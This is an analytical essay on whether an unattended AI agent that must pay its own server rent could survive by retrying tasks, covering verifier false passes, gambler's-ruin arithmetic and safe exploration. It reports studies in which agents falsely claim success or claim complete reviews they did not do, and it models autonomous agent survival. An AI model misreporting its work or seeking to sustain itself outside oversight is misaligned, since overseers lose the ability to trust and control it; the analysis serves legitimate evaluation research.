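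The method depends on several assumptions that cannot be confirmed from METR's data. Runs of the same task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and the horizon curve must have a particular shape. The test also treats a one-hour task as equivalent to the first hour of a longer one, although METR never ran the same task at two lengths. Zhao, the preprint's sole author, acknowledges that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. The argument that the hazard cannot be inferred from horizon curves rests on established results in statistics, so it is better supported than the finding that the hazard rises.

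A rising hazard would greatly increase the number of attempts needed by an agent that starts over after every failure. With c = 2, which is close to Zhao's central estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex, an agent with an even chance of completing a task one horizon long would have a 6 per cent chance at two horizons and a 1 in 2^100 chance at ten. Whether saving progress would help depends on why the hazard rises. If errors build up in the conversation, the agent could save its work and continue in a fresh one. If the later parts of long tasks are harder than the time humans take on them suggests, a fresh conversation would not make them easier. Zhao's analysis is compatible with both explanations.

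### Continuing the conversation or starting afresh

Experiments that edit a model's history can show whether errors build up in this way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

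The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were better at handling a long history but no better at handling errors in it. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct and got worse as the researchers added errors. Removing older turns from the history reduced this loss of accuracy.

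Qwen3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this weakness. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Many current agents use thinking models, so the effect may matter less to them than to the models of 2025. The task is also artificial, because the model never has to choose what to do next. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent resembled the same problem, but this was a subjective reading of cases in which agents kept repeating mistakes.

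In a related test, Serval (2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for up to 400 steps with thinking turned off. The model made no errors in a simple running count over 8,000 undisturbed steps. When Serval raised the count by ten once, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. An exact reminder of the true count before each later message corrected it within two steps. The test doesn't replicate Sinha and colleagues' result, because it shows one error persisting rather than errors becoming more frequent, and it doesn't cover thinking models. Still, it suggests that an agent should keep important numbers in a reliable file outside the conversation.

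Starting afresh removes the old errors, but the agent may make them again. Gumaan (2026) studied six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in *Feedback That Backfires*. When the conversation contained a failed command and its error message, the models became more likely to issue that command again. With four commands to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6 to 54 per cent. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command's text, regardless of the error message's content.

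But deleting the failure and retrying from the same starting point produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving it in, with no change in task success. A model that always picks its most likely output will repeat itself when given the same input. Replacing the failed command with a short description of the error removed about three quarters of the effect. A fresh start therefore needs something new, such as a description of what went wrong or some randomness in the model's choices.

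*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) tries to estimate how much an agent's success rate falls when it retries in the same conversation. Its model gives the first attempt a success rate of p₀ and every later attempt a lower rate, p₁. Yang fitted the model to a company's figures for a coding agent that solved 76.1 per cent of problems in one attempt and 81.2 per cent within three, which gave a p₁ of only 11.3 per cent. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6 per cent. But differences in difficulty between the problems could produce the same shortfall. Yang's own comparison includes an agent that started afresh each time and rose from 33.2 to 49.5 per cent over five attempts, when independent attempts at equally hard problems would have reached 86.7 per cent. The figures therefore do not show how much of the shortfall comes from continuing the old conversation.

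An old conversation can also contain useful experience. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent recovered from one error and later made another. Agents recovered from 76 per cent of later errors of the same type as the first, but only 47.5 per cent of those of a different type. Part of this gap may exist because some types of error are easier to recover from than others, but the result is still evidence against deleting the whole conversation after a failure.

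Zhuang and colleagues compared the options directly, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with no limit on time or steps. A run ended only when the agent solved the task or failed the same requirement five times in a row. Agents that continued from their current state stopped improving first. Agents that restarted with notes on their earlier attempts eventually solved more tasks, and those that returned to a chosen earlier point with such notes solved the most. Every agent had a reliable outside check that identified the first unmet requirement, which made it much easier to know when to go back.

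Notes also help when the same task comes back, as paying for a server does every month. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent faced each of 185 earlier mistakes three more times, with up to two full tries each time. It succeeded all three times in 9.7 per cent of cases with plain retries and 18.9 per cent with stored lessons. After the agent had corrected a mistake once, the correction still worked at the third encounter 42.9 per cent of the time with plain retries and 67.3 per cent with stored lessons.

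## Can the agent tell which attempt succeeded?

A retrying agent needs a rule for when to stop, because stopping too early leaves it with a failed attempt, while continuing after a success wastes money and may spoil a good result. The obvious rule is to retry until the verifier accepts an attempt, but this is only as reliable as the verifier, and coverage figures don't account for the verifier's mistakes.

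Let c be the share of correct results that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong results that it accepts. On each attempt, the agent produces a correct result and accepts it with probability pc, or produces a wrong result and accepts it with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise it tries again. The result it finally accepts is therefore correct with probability

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Each new attempt brings another chance of success and another chance of a false pass, always in the same proportion. Allowing more attempts makes the agent more likely to accept one, but does not make the accepted attempt more likely to be correct.

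Suppose an agent succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts (p = 0.05), accepts 90 per cent of its correct results (c = 0.90) and accepts 38 per cent of its wrong ones (f = 0.38). It accepts 41 per cent of all attempts, so it stops after 2.5 attempts on average, although it would need 20 on average to succeed. Only about 11 per cent of the results it accepts are correct, so most of its runs end in a false pass. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports averages close to these values of c and f, but for ten agents with much higher success rates, so this example is only an illustration.

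The table shows how often an accepted result is correct for other values of p and f, with c = 0.90 throughout.

| Per-attempt success rate | f = 38% | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 21% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 11% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 48% | 90% |

A weak agent needs a better verifier than a strong one. If an agent succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, its verifier can accept only about one in every 400 wrong results if the agent is to be right 95 per cent of the time when it stops. Rejecting correct results matters less. A verifier that never accepts a wrong result but rejects half of the correct ones only doubles the average number of attempts. However, repeating some completed actions, such as payments, does harm.

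On an impossible task, p is zero and every accepted result is wrong. With f = 1 per cent, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a wrong result within 299 attempts, and with unlimited retries it will eventually accept one.

False passes also make saved progress less reliable. Suppose the earlier ten-horizon task is saved in ten stretches, each with an even chance of success. With c = 0.90 and f = 0.38, each saved stretch is sound 70 per cent of the time, so all ten are sound only 3 per cent of the time. If f falls to 0.01, all ten are sound 90 per cent of the time. These figures assume that faulty stretches are never discovered later, which is too pessimistic for some tasks.

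### Retrying against imperfect tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few tests, which served as the verifier. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted solutions were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 solutions to every HumanEval problem and 50 to every MBPP problem.

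The weaker the model, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. For some models, solutions that passed the tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries would have let those models match GPT-4o. One incorrect program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. It was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers.

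The researchers suspect that weaker models understand the problems less well and so write more fragile code. But the formula predicts such a gap even if the tests catch the same share of wrong solutions from every model. Suppose the tests accept all correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Accepted solutions are then correct 98 per cent of the time for a model with p = 80 per cent, but only 71 per cent of the time for a model with p = 20 per cent. A third model that succeeds on 75 per cent of its first attempts would be correct more often than the weaker model, however many times the weaker model retried.

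Stroebl and colleagues then penalized false passes. A correct accepted solution earned one point, a false pass lost between zero and eight points, and giving up without an accepted solution scored zero. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though the scoring did not penalize computing use. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

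If a correct result earns one point and a false pass loses four, attempting a task raises the expected score only when more than 80 per cent of accepted results are correct. In the first example, only 11 per cent of the agent's accepted results are correct, so it would break even only if a false pass lost about an eighth of a point.

If p is known and fixed, an accepted result is equally reliable at every attempt, so the formula gives no reason to stop after five. Results accepted later are less reliable when p varies between tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have p = 50 per cent and half have p = 1 per cent, with c = 0.90 and f = 0.05. A result accepted at the first attempt is correct 86 per cent of the time. By the eleventh attempt, nearly all the tasks still open are hard ones, and a result accepted then is correct only 17 per cent of the time. An agent with a single task of unknown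 difficulty should likewise trust a pass less the longer it has been failing.

The study covers small coding problems and models released in 2024 or earlier, so the limit of five attempts may not apply elsewhere. For some models, false passes increased only slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when false passes did little harm. The researchers could not explain why these models differed from the others. The setting was also favourable in one respect, since people had written the tests, which accepted every correct solution. An unattended agent usually has to write its own tests.

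### How well agents check their own work

Luo and colleagues studied agents that devise their own checks. Ten agents attempted 89 command-line tasks three times each. Three language models read the record of each run, marked where the agent first had a complete solution, and classified what its next checks showed. The researchers then recreated the agent's files from that point and ran the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw, on them.

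The agents checked their work in 99.5 per cent of the runs with a complete solution. On average, these checks detected 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed the agents' checks, only 51.52 per cent were correct, and the agents repaired only 49.36 per cent of the errors they detected. The table gives rounded figures for five of the agents and the average of all ten.

| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions correct | Detected errors repaired | Final result correct |
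|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

Qwen3.5-9B detected a larger share of its wrong solutions than GPT-5.5 did, perhaps because its mistakes were cruder. The solutions it passed were still much less likely to be correct than those GPT-5.5 passed, because it produced so few correct solutions. Putting its values of p, c and f into the formula also gives about 30 per cent.

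Self-checking clearly helped these agents. The share of correct results rose from 32 per cent for the first complete solutions to 57 per cent at the end of the runs. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 93 per cent of the time, so an agent can generally trust a failed check, but it should be much warier of a passed one. The agents that repaired errors most reliably also had the best final results, with a correlation of 0.98, although both may simply reflect how capable each model is.

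The classification of the checks is less certain than the test results. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three models that read the records gave the right labels 77 to 87 per cent of the time.

Small models can be trained to check their work better. The researchers let a small model produce a solution, had the stronger GLM-5.2 check and repair it, and trained the small model on GLM-5.2's part of the work. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 26.6 to 36.3 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B's from 46.4 to 63.3 per cent. Across the three models they trained, somewhat more than half of the gain came from what the model did after its first complete solution. A developer could train a model this way before release, and an agent built on it would not need the stronger model's help later, though the trained 9B model still failed nearly two thirds of the tasks.

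### False claims of success

Some agents declare success without checking, or despite evidence of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the outcomes of 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. In a typical case, an agent told a customer it had issued a refund, but the database contained no refund. In the airline and retail tasks, 45 to 48 per cent of the failed runs ended with a false claim of success.

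The rate varied widely between models. It was 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Advani classified the messages by searching for set phrases, and human readers agreed with 91.5 per cent of the labels in a sample of 200.

A second set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in shopping, music and payment apps. The agents recorded success or failure in a database, so the result did not depend on wording. In 75.8 per cent of the failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded a success. The runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and the figure excludes the many runs in which the agent recorded nothing.

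If the retry loop ends when the agent claims success, these percentages are rough estimates of f. The overall rates for the airline and retail tasks and for AppWorld are higher than the 38 per cent in the first example, although GPT-5.2's rate is well below it. An agent that wrongly claims success does not use its remaining attempts.

An agent can also misreport how much of the work it has done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

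By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4 per cent of these incomplete reviews, either claiming a complete review (52.8 per cent) or not mentioning the unopened files (27.5 per cent). The four open-weight models gave misleading reports in 65 to 85 per cent of their incomplete reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32 per cent.

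Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents, which are agents to which the main agent assigns parts of the work. Subagents helped the agents open more files, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates do not apply to agent work in general. The researchers used only five scenarios and built them to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the mistake matters even when there is no user to mislead, because an unattended agent has to rely on its own notes. Pakhomov and colleagues found that recent models depend heavily on such records, and an agent will probably not return to a job that its notes list as complete.

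The surrounding program could prevent some of these errors. Smyth and colleagues measured which files an agent had opened by processing its log automatically, without asking a model. A program could do the same during a run and send the agent back to the files it had missed. But an agent that has opened every file can still misjudge what is in them.

### Checking again and asking another model

An agent can repeat an unreliable check. If the checks erred independently, repetition would soon make up for a poor verifier. For example, if the agent with p = 5 per cent, c = 0.90 and f = 0.38 accepted only results that passed every check, an accepted result would be correct 62 per cent of the time with four checks and 96 per cent of the time with seven. Seven checks would also reject about half of the correct results, but the only consequence would be more attempts.

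In practice, a model that overlooks a fault once will often overlook it again, because it examines the same evidence with the same assumptions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply a formula from survey statistics to a similar problem, the value of repeated samples from one model. If any two of n samples have correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

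n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent samples, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. The formula is about the precision of averages, so it is only a rough guide to repeated checks. At ρ = 0.5, any number of samples is worth at most two independent ones. Two independent checks would raise the example agent from 11 to 23 per cent.

When a task has a definite answer, the agent can instead produce many answers and choose the most common one. This fails if the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 per cent, and various others the rest. With enough answers, the vote almost always picks that wrong answer, so voting does worse than taking a single answer. Bay and Yearick conclude that such votes stop improving within a few dozen samples, and that further sampling adds nothing or makes the choice worse, even while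 coverage keeps rising. Voting also helps little with a task like renting a server, where the agent has to act before it has anything to check.

A second model may also fail to tell whether the agent succeeded. Advani had five models judge whether τ²-bench agents had succeeded, using several different prompts. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to believe confident closing messages, whether or not the action had worked.

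A simple statistical classifier based on the words in the closing messages scored about 0.83 and runs in about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. But it has to learn from examples of real and false successes, so an agent would first need another way to find its false successes. The classifier's accuracy also dropped sharply when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. Even on familiar tasks, when it flagged a tenth of the runs as suspicious, half of the flags were wrong.

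Judges may also fail because they lack the evidence they need. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this with an agent that edited a sign-up website over six rounds. The sign-ups came from simulated visitors that the agent couldn't access. After each round, one of three verifiers decided whether to keep the change: the agent's own claim, a stronger model that read the files and the changes, or the measured number of sign-ups. Each verifier was tested in three runs, for 54 rounds in total.

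The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 56 per cent of them. Runs that relied on these claims therefore kept every change. Sign-ups in those runs rose from 33 to an average peak of 95. They then fell to 77 as the agent, with no way of knowing that it should stop, kept adding plausible changes that drove visitors away.

The stronger model was more selective, but it accepted 40 per cent of the harmful changes and rejected 38 per cent of the helpful ones. Its runs ended at 87 sign-ups. When measured sign-ups determined which changes were kept, the runs ended at 113, or at 110 if the agent learned only whether its change had been kept and not the number of sign-ups.

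The stronger model did much better on a second task, in which the website had to meet five stated requirements, such as a form with an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. The files showed whether the site met them, and every change the model accepted was a real improvement. The agent's own claims were still unreliable, and half of the changes accepted because of those claims achieved nothing.

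Park and Choi describe the experiment as a pilot with one agent, simulated visitors and three runs per condition, so the exact numbers of sign-ups mean little. Accepting changes based on the measured number also could not let a harmful one through, because that number defined harm. The contrast between the two tasks is more informative, because the same model judged both. This contrast suggests that a better judge cannot replace checking the result directly.

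### Tasks that report their own result

An agent can directly check many of the things it needs for survival. It can test whether a server answers a request from another machine, whether a payment has appeared in the account, and whether a password opens the account it belongs to. In these cases, f is close to zero, so the agent can retry until it succeeds and be fairly sure that it has. This is the best reply to the argument from false passes, and it means the simple retry arithmetic largely holds for these tasks.

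Advani's results fit this reply. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where the simulated customer could check the state of the phone, only 3 per cent of failures ended in a false claim of success, compared with almost half in the other two areas. That was only 15 cases, and the telecom tasks may differ in other ways. In AppWorld, false claims made up 94.5 per cent of failures in a music app but 65.2 per cent in a shopping app, where an agent can check whether an order exists. Even in the shopping app, agents often didn't check, so the visible result didn't help them.

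The agent also has to check the right thing. A server can respond while still running last week's faulty program, and a payment can appear as pending and then fail. A poor measure can also make a failed attempt look successful. In Park and Choi's experiment, removing the email verification step raised the number of sign-ups, which counted as an improvement, but some of the new sign-ups might have been worthless to a real business.

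Other results come late. An agent that does freelance work may wait weeks to learn whether the client will pay, and a backup may look fine until the agent needs to restore it. If a late result does no harm, a false pass only wastes time. The agent that is right 11 per cent of the time when it stops would go through eight false passes on average before a real success. If each took a week to discover, the agent would lose about two months. That delay is tolerable without a deadline, but not if the server rent is due at the end of the month.

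Late results also limit how many attempts fit before a deadline. If the agent must wait ten days to learn the outcome of each attempt, it can make only three consecutive attempts in a month. At p = 5 per cent, this gives it a 14 per cent chance of success, even if every attempt is free. Running attempts at the same time would help with some tasks, such as applying for several jobs, but not when each attempt depends on the outcome of the one before.

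Some failures have no effect that the agent can see. If it accidentally publishes an access key, the key still works. A service may flag the agent's account as suspicious but let it continue for a while. In these cases, the agent's checks accept both the safe outcome and the dangerous one, so c and f are both 1 and the formula gives p, the same as with no verifier.

Retrying cannot correct such a failure, because the agent does not know it has failed. It may learn of the leaked key only when its money is gone, or of the suspicion only when the service closes its account. By then it may no longer have the money or the account it needs to try again.

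## What does a small chance of ruin per attempt do to the odds?

An agent that can always try again needs only patience, but an agent that may lose its files, money or accounts is in a race between success and ruin. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, ends in ruin with probability r, and otherwise changes nothing. Let S be the probability that success comes first, with no limit on the number of attempts. The agent succeeds at once with probability p, and with probability 1 − p − r it is back where it started, so

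S = p + (1 − p − r)S

and therefore

S = p / (p + r)

With p = 5 per cent and r = 0.1 per cent, success comes first 98 per cent of the time. More time cannot raise this figure, because the formula already allows unlimited attempts. After 59 attempts, about 94 per cent of such agents would have succeeded and 2 per cent would have been ruined. The rest would still be trying, and further attempts would split them between the two outcomes in the same ratio of 50 to 1. Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the seventeenth century. It is known as gambler's ruin, after a gambler who keeps betting until he reaches a target or goes broke.

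A 2 per cent chance of ruin may be tolerable for a single task. But if the agent has to complete m such tasks in a row, its chance of finishing them all is (p/(p + r))^m, or about 14 per cent for a hundred tasks. On average, the agent completes p/r = 50 tasks before ruin.

| Success rate (p) | Ruin rate (r) | 1 task | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
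| 5% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 16% | 0.000001% |

The first two rows are identical because only the ratio of r to p matters. An agent that needs ten times as many attempts per success must face a tenth of the risk on each attempt to have the same odds. For a 95 per cent chance of completing a hundred tasks, an agent with p = 5 per cent must keep its risk of ruin to about one in 39,000 per attempt.

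Most of the danger comes from the hardest tasks. Suppose that half of a hundred tasks have p = 50 per cent, the other half have p = 1 per cent, and r is 0.1 per cent throughout. The agent has a 0.8 per cent chance of finishing the list, because it makes nearly all its attempts on the hard half. Putting the average p of 25.5 per cent into the formula would wrongly give 68 per cent. If even one task is impossible (p = 0), an agent that never gives up will eventually ruin itself, however small r is. It can avoid this by giving up only if it can do without that task.

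Saving progress also lowers the risk of ruin, because the agent needs fewer attempts to finish a long task. Under the half-life model, an agent that must restart a ten-horizon task after every failure has p = 1/1,024, so with r = 0.1 per cent it has only a 49 per cent chance of succeeding before ruin. If it can save its work after each horizon, each of the ten stretches has p = 50 per cent, and its chance of finishing the whole task rises to 98 per cent. This assumes that the shorter attempts are as dangerous as the full ones, which probably understates the benefit.

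### Survival as a list without an end

An agent that has to survive gets new tasks every month, so it can't stop taking risks after finishing one list. If it has four necessary tasks a month, each with p = 5 per cent and r = 0.1 per cent, it has a 39 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 6 per cent chance of lasting three. Missed deadlines, which these figures leave out, would lower its chances further.

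With any constant risk, the chance of surviving forever is zero. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start from this fact and propose copying as the remedy, but they also consider a single individual whose risk falls over time. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the probabilities of ruin in successive periods, each for an agent that has survived until then. The chance of surviving T periods is

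(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_T)

Let R be the sum of these ruin rates. The product is at least 1 − R and at most e^(−R). If R grows without limit as the periods go on, the upper bound falls to zero, so ruin is certain. If R stays finite, the rates after some point add up to less than 1, and an agent that reaches that point has some chance of never being ruined. The agent has some chance of reaching it unless one of the earlier rates is 100 per cent.

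A falling risk is not enough by itself. The table compares three agents that all start with a 1 per cent risk.

| Risk in period t | Survives 100 periods | 1,000 periods | 1,000,000 periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/t² | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The sum of 1/t² over all periods is π²/6, or about 1.64, so the third agent's total risk is only 1.64 per cent. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) expresses such totals as "years at risk". By this measure, an endless life with this pattern is about as dangerous as 1.64 years at the initial risk. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so the second agent is certain to fail eventually. If its risk fell slightly faster, as 0.01/t^1.01, it would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving forever.

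But the second agent's chance of survival takes about 7 × 10²⁹ periods to fall to one half, which at one period a day is far longer than the age of the universe. In practice, then, the total risk over the years in question matters more than whether an infinite sum converges. The important difference in the table is between a risk that stays at 1 per cent and one that falls.

The gambler's ruin problem shows one way the risk can fall. A gambler who bets one coin at a time in a fair game, against an opponent with unlimited money, will eventually go broke. If he has a 55 per cent chance of winning each bet and starts with ten coins, his chance of ever going broke is 13 per cent. With thirty coins, it is 0.2 per cent. As his winnings accumulate, it takes a longer run of bad luck to ruin him. An agent that reliably earned more than it spent could build the same protection against running out of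 money, but a large balance would not help an agent that had deleted its own program.

### Can learning or caution reduce the risk fast enough?

People usually become safer with practice, and an agent that keeps notes might too. But an agent cannot learn from its own ruin, so it has to learn from near misses, from what it already knows, or from somebody else.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, have studied this problem as "safe exploration". Many of their methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that any situation can be reached from any other. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as assuming that any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They point out that the assumption rarely holds in practice, since a robot helicopter that crashes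 while learning to fly cannot repair itself.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that without that assumption, trial and error can end in an agent's destruction or incapacitation. Their theorem covers agents guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. To keep that guarantee, an agent has to try everything again and again, because one more try might bring the highest possible reward forever. If some course of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, endless repetition makes destruction certain unless the agent loses the ability to reach it, which the researchers count as incapacitation. The proof also assumes that the real environment does not offer near-perfect rewards forever.

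Language-model agents have no such guarantee and need not try everything, so this does not show that they are doomed. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that sensibly stops exploring. One action always gives half a point. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and a full point after it, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action is worthwhile at the start, but if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it should be 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a point, and further tries are no longer worthwhile. An agent that stops taking a risk altogether has a finite total risk from it, although it may miss a large reward.

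Spreading risky attempts over a longer time is less effective. If every attempt has the same r and the agent makes them on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it still makes infinitely many, so ruin is delayed but still certain. An agent that has to pay for a server every month cannot space its attempts out this far.

Standard methods in learning theory usually have a weaker goal than indefinite survival, which is to bring the average loss from mistakes per step down to zero. The agent with risk 0.01/t would meet that goal because its average risk approaches zero, but its total risk grows without limit. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead looks for an agent whose total chance of catastrophe approaches that of a mentor it can consult. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that consults the mentor less and less often is nearly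 certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. An agent can succeed while consulting less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also earn rewards. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates why an agent needs help. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that knows nothing about the two actions cannot tell which to choose, and it gets only one try. The paper sorts the known ways around this into three groups, in which all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or it gets outside help. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise deals with irreversible situations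 by letting the agent call a human to bring it back.

An unattended agent has no such human, and some of its errors are not recoverable, so it depends mostly on prior knowledge. Here a language model has an advantage over the agents in these proofs, many of which start with no knowledge. It has read about deleted databases and stolen passwords, so it does not need to delete files to learn what would happen. Consulting a stronger model might also help. Cohen and colleagues allow the mentor to be another program, provided that it is trustworthy. But prior knowledge helps least in unfamiliar situations, and a second model may have the same blind spots as the first.

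### Caution, and what it costs

A cautious agent can restrict itself to actions from which it expects to recover. Moldovan and Abbeel call a plan δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get back to its starting point with probability at least δ. Checking whether such plans exist is computationally very hard in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check but rules out some safe plans. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that starts from situations known to be safe and expands to similar ones, avoiding places where the agent could get stuck.

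Moldovan and Abbeel show that safety depends on whole plans rather than single actions, so a list of permitted actions would be simpler but not enough. For instance, buying one hour of computing may be harmless, while buying it a thousand times empties the account. The agent must also know the recovery route. If the way back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a way back always exists, but the agent may still choose the wrong direction. The chances of a safe return also multiply across separate trips, so an agent with a 99 per cent chance of returning from each of a hundred trips has a 37 per cent chance of returning from all of them.

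Undoing mistakes could reduce r much further. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), a method that returned the agent to an earlier state after a bad move cut catastrophic failures by more than 99 per cent in two benchmark environments, compared with a simple learning algorithm. If the agent with p = 5 per cent and r = 0.1 per cent could cut r by 99 per cent, its chance of completing a hundred tasks would rise from 14 to 98 per cent. However, the test environments were small, and the method could restore the earlier state in them. *Planarian* (2026) proposes saved states for agents that work on ordinary computers, but restoring one cannot reverse a payment.

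*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. It argues that a better model, prompt or planner cannot make the last two kinds easier to undo, and that only different tools can. This is true once the agent has acted, but a better model may still avoid taking a harmful action.

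An agent can also screen its actions before taking them. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's tool calls by how reversible their effects are, and gives zero to any with external side effects. Refusing all such actions would prevent many errors, but it would also stop the agent from sending messages and paying bills. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which studies agents that may quit a task, treats this as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Caution improves the odds only if it lowers the ratio of r to p. Halving both leaves the odds unchanged and doubles the number of attempts.

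Screening, undoing and better tools mostly divide the risk by some factor. Dividing a constant risk by a hundred makes the agent last a hundred times as long on average, but its ruin rates still add up without limit. The sum stays finite only if the agent keeps improving indefinitely, with its ruin rate falling faster than 1/t. Eubanks similarly concludes that any single system that cannot copy itself must continually get better at predicting its environment. He lets such a system "pass", observing without taking part, any number of times, whereas an agent with bills to pay loses money while it waits.

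Eubanks argues that a system which rewrites itself to improve might remove the rule that keeps it alive, and that no general method can detect this in advance for every possible program. A particular change can still be checked carefully, but the check may be wrong. The agent also can't control some risks, such as its hosting company going out of business. If these alone amount to 1 per cent a month, the agent will last no more than about eight years on average, however much it learns. A single unattended agent therefore looks very unlikely to survive indefinitely, while its survival for months or years depends on how small r is.

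### How many clean attempts would show that r is small?

If an agent makes n attempts without ruin, r is probably small, but it may not be zero. If r were 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5 per cent. A clean record therefore puts r below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

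To show that r is below 0.1 per cent, an evaluator needs about 3,000 clean attempts, or three weeks of continuous work at ten minutes each. If one attempt ends in ruin, the total needed rises to about 4,700. Showing that r is below one in 39,000, the rate that gave a 95 per cent chance of completing a hundred tasks, takes about 117,000 clean attempts, or more than two years. The 48 runs by Kinniment and colleagues could not have shown that r was below about 6 per cent, even if none had contained a dangerous error.

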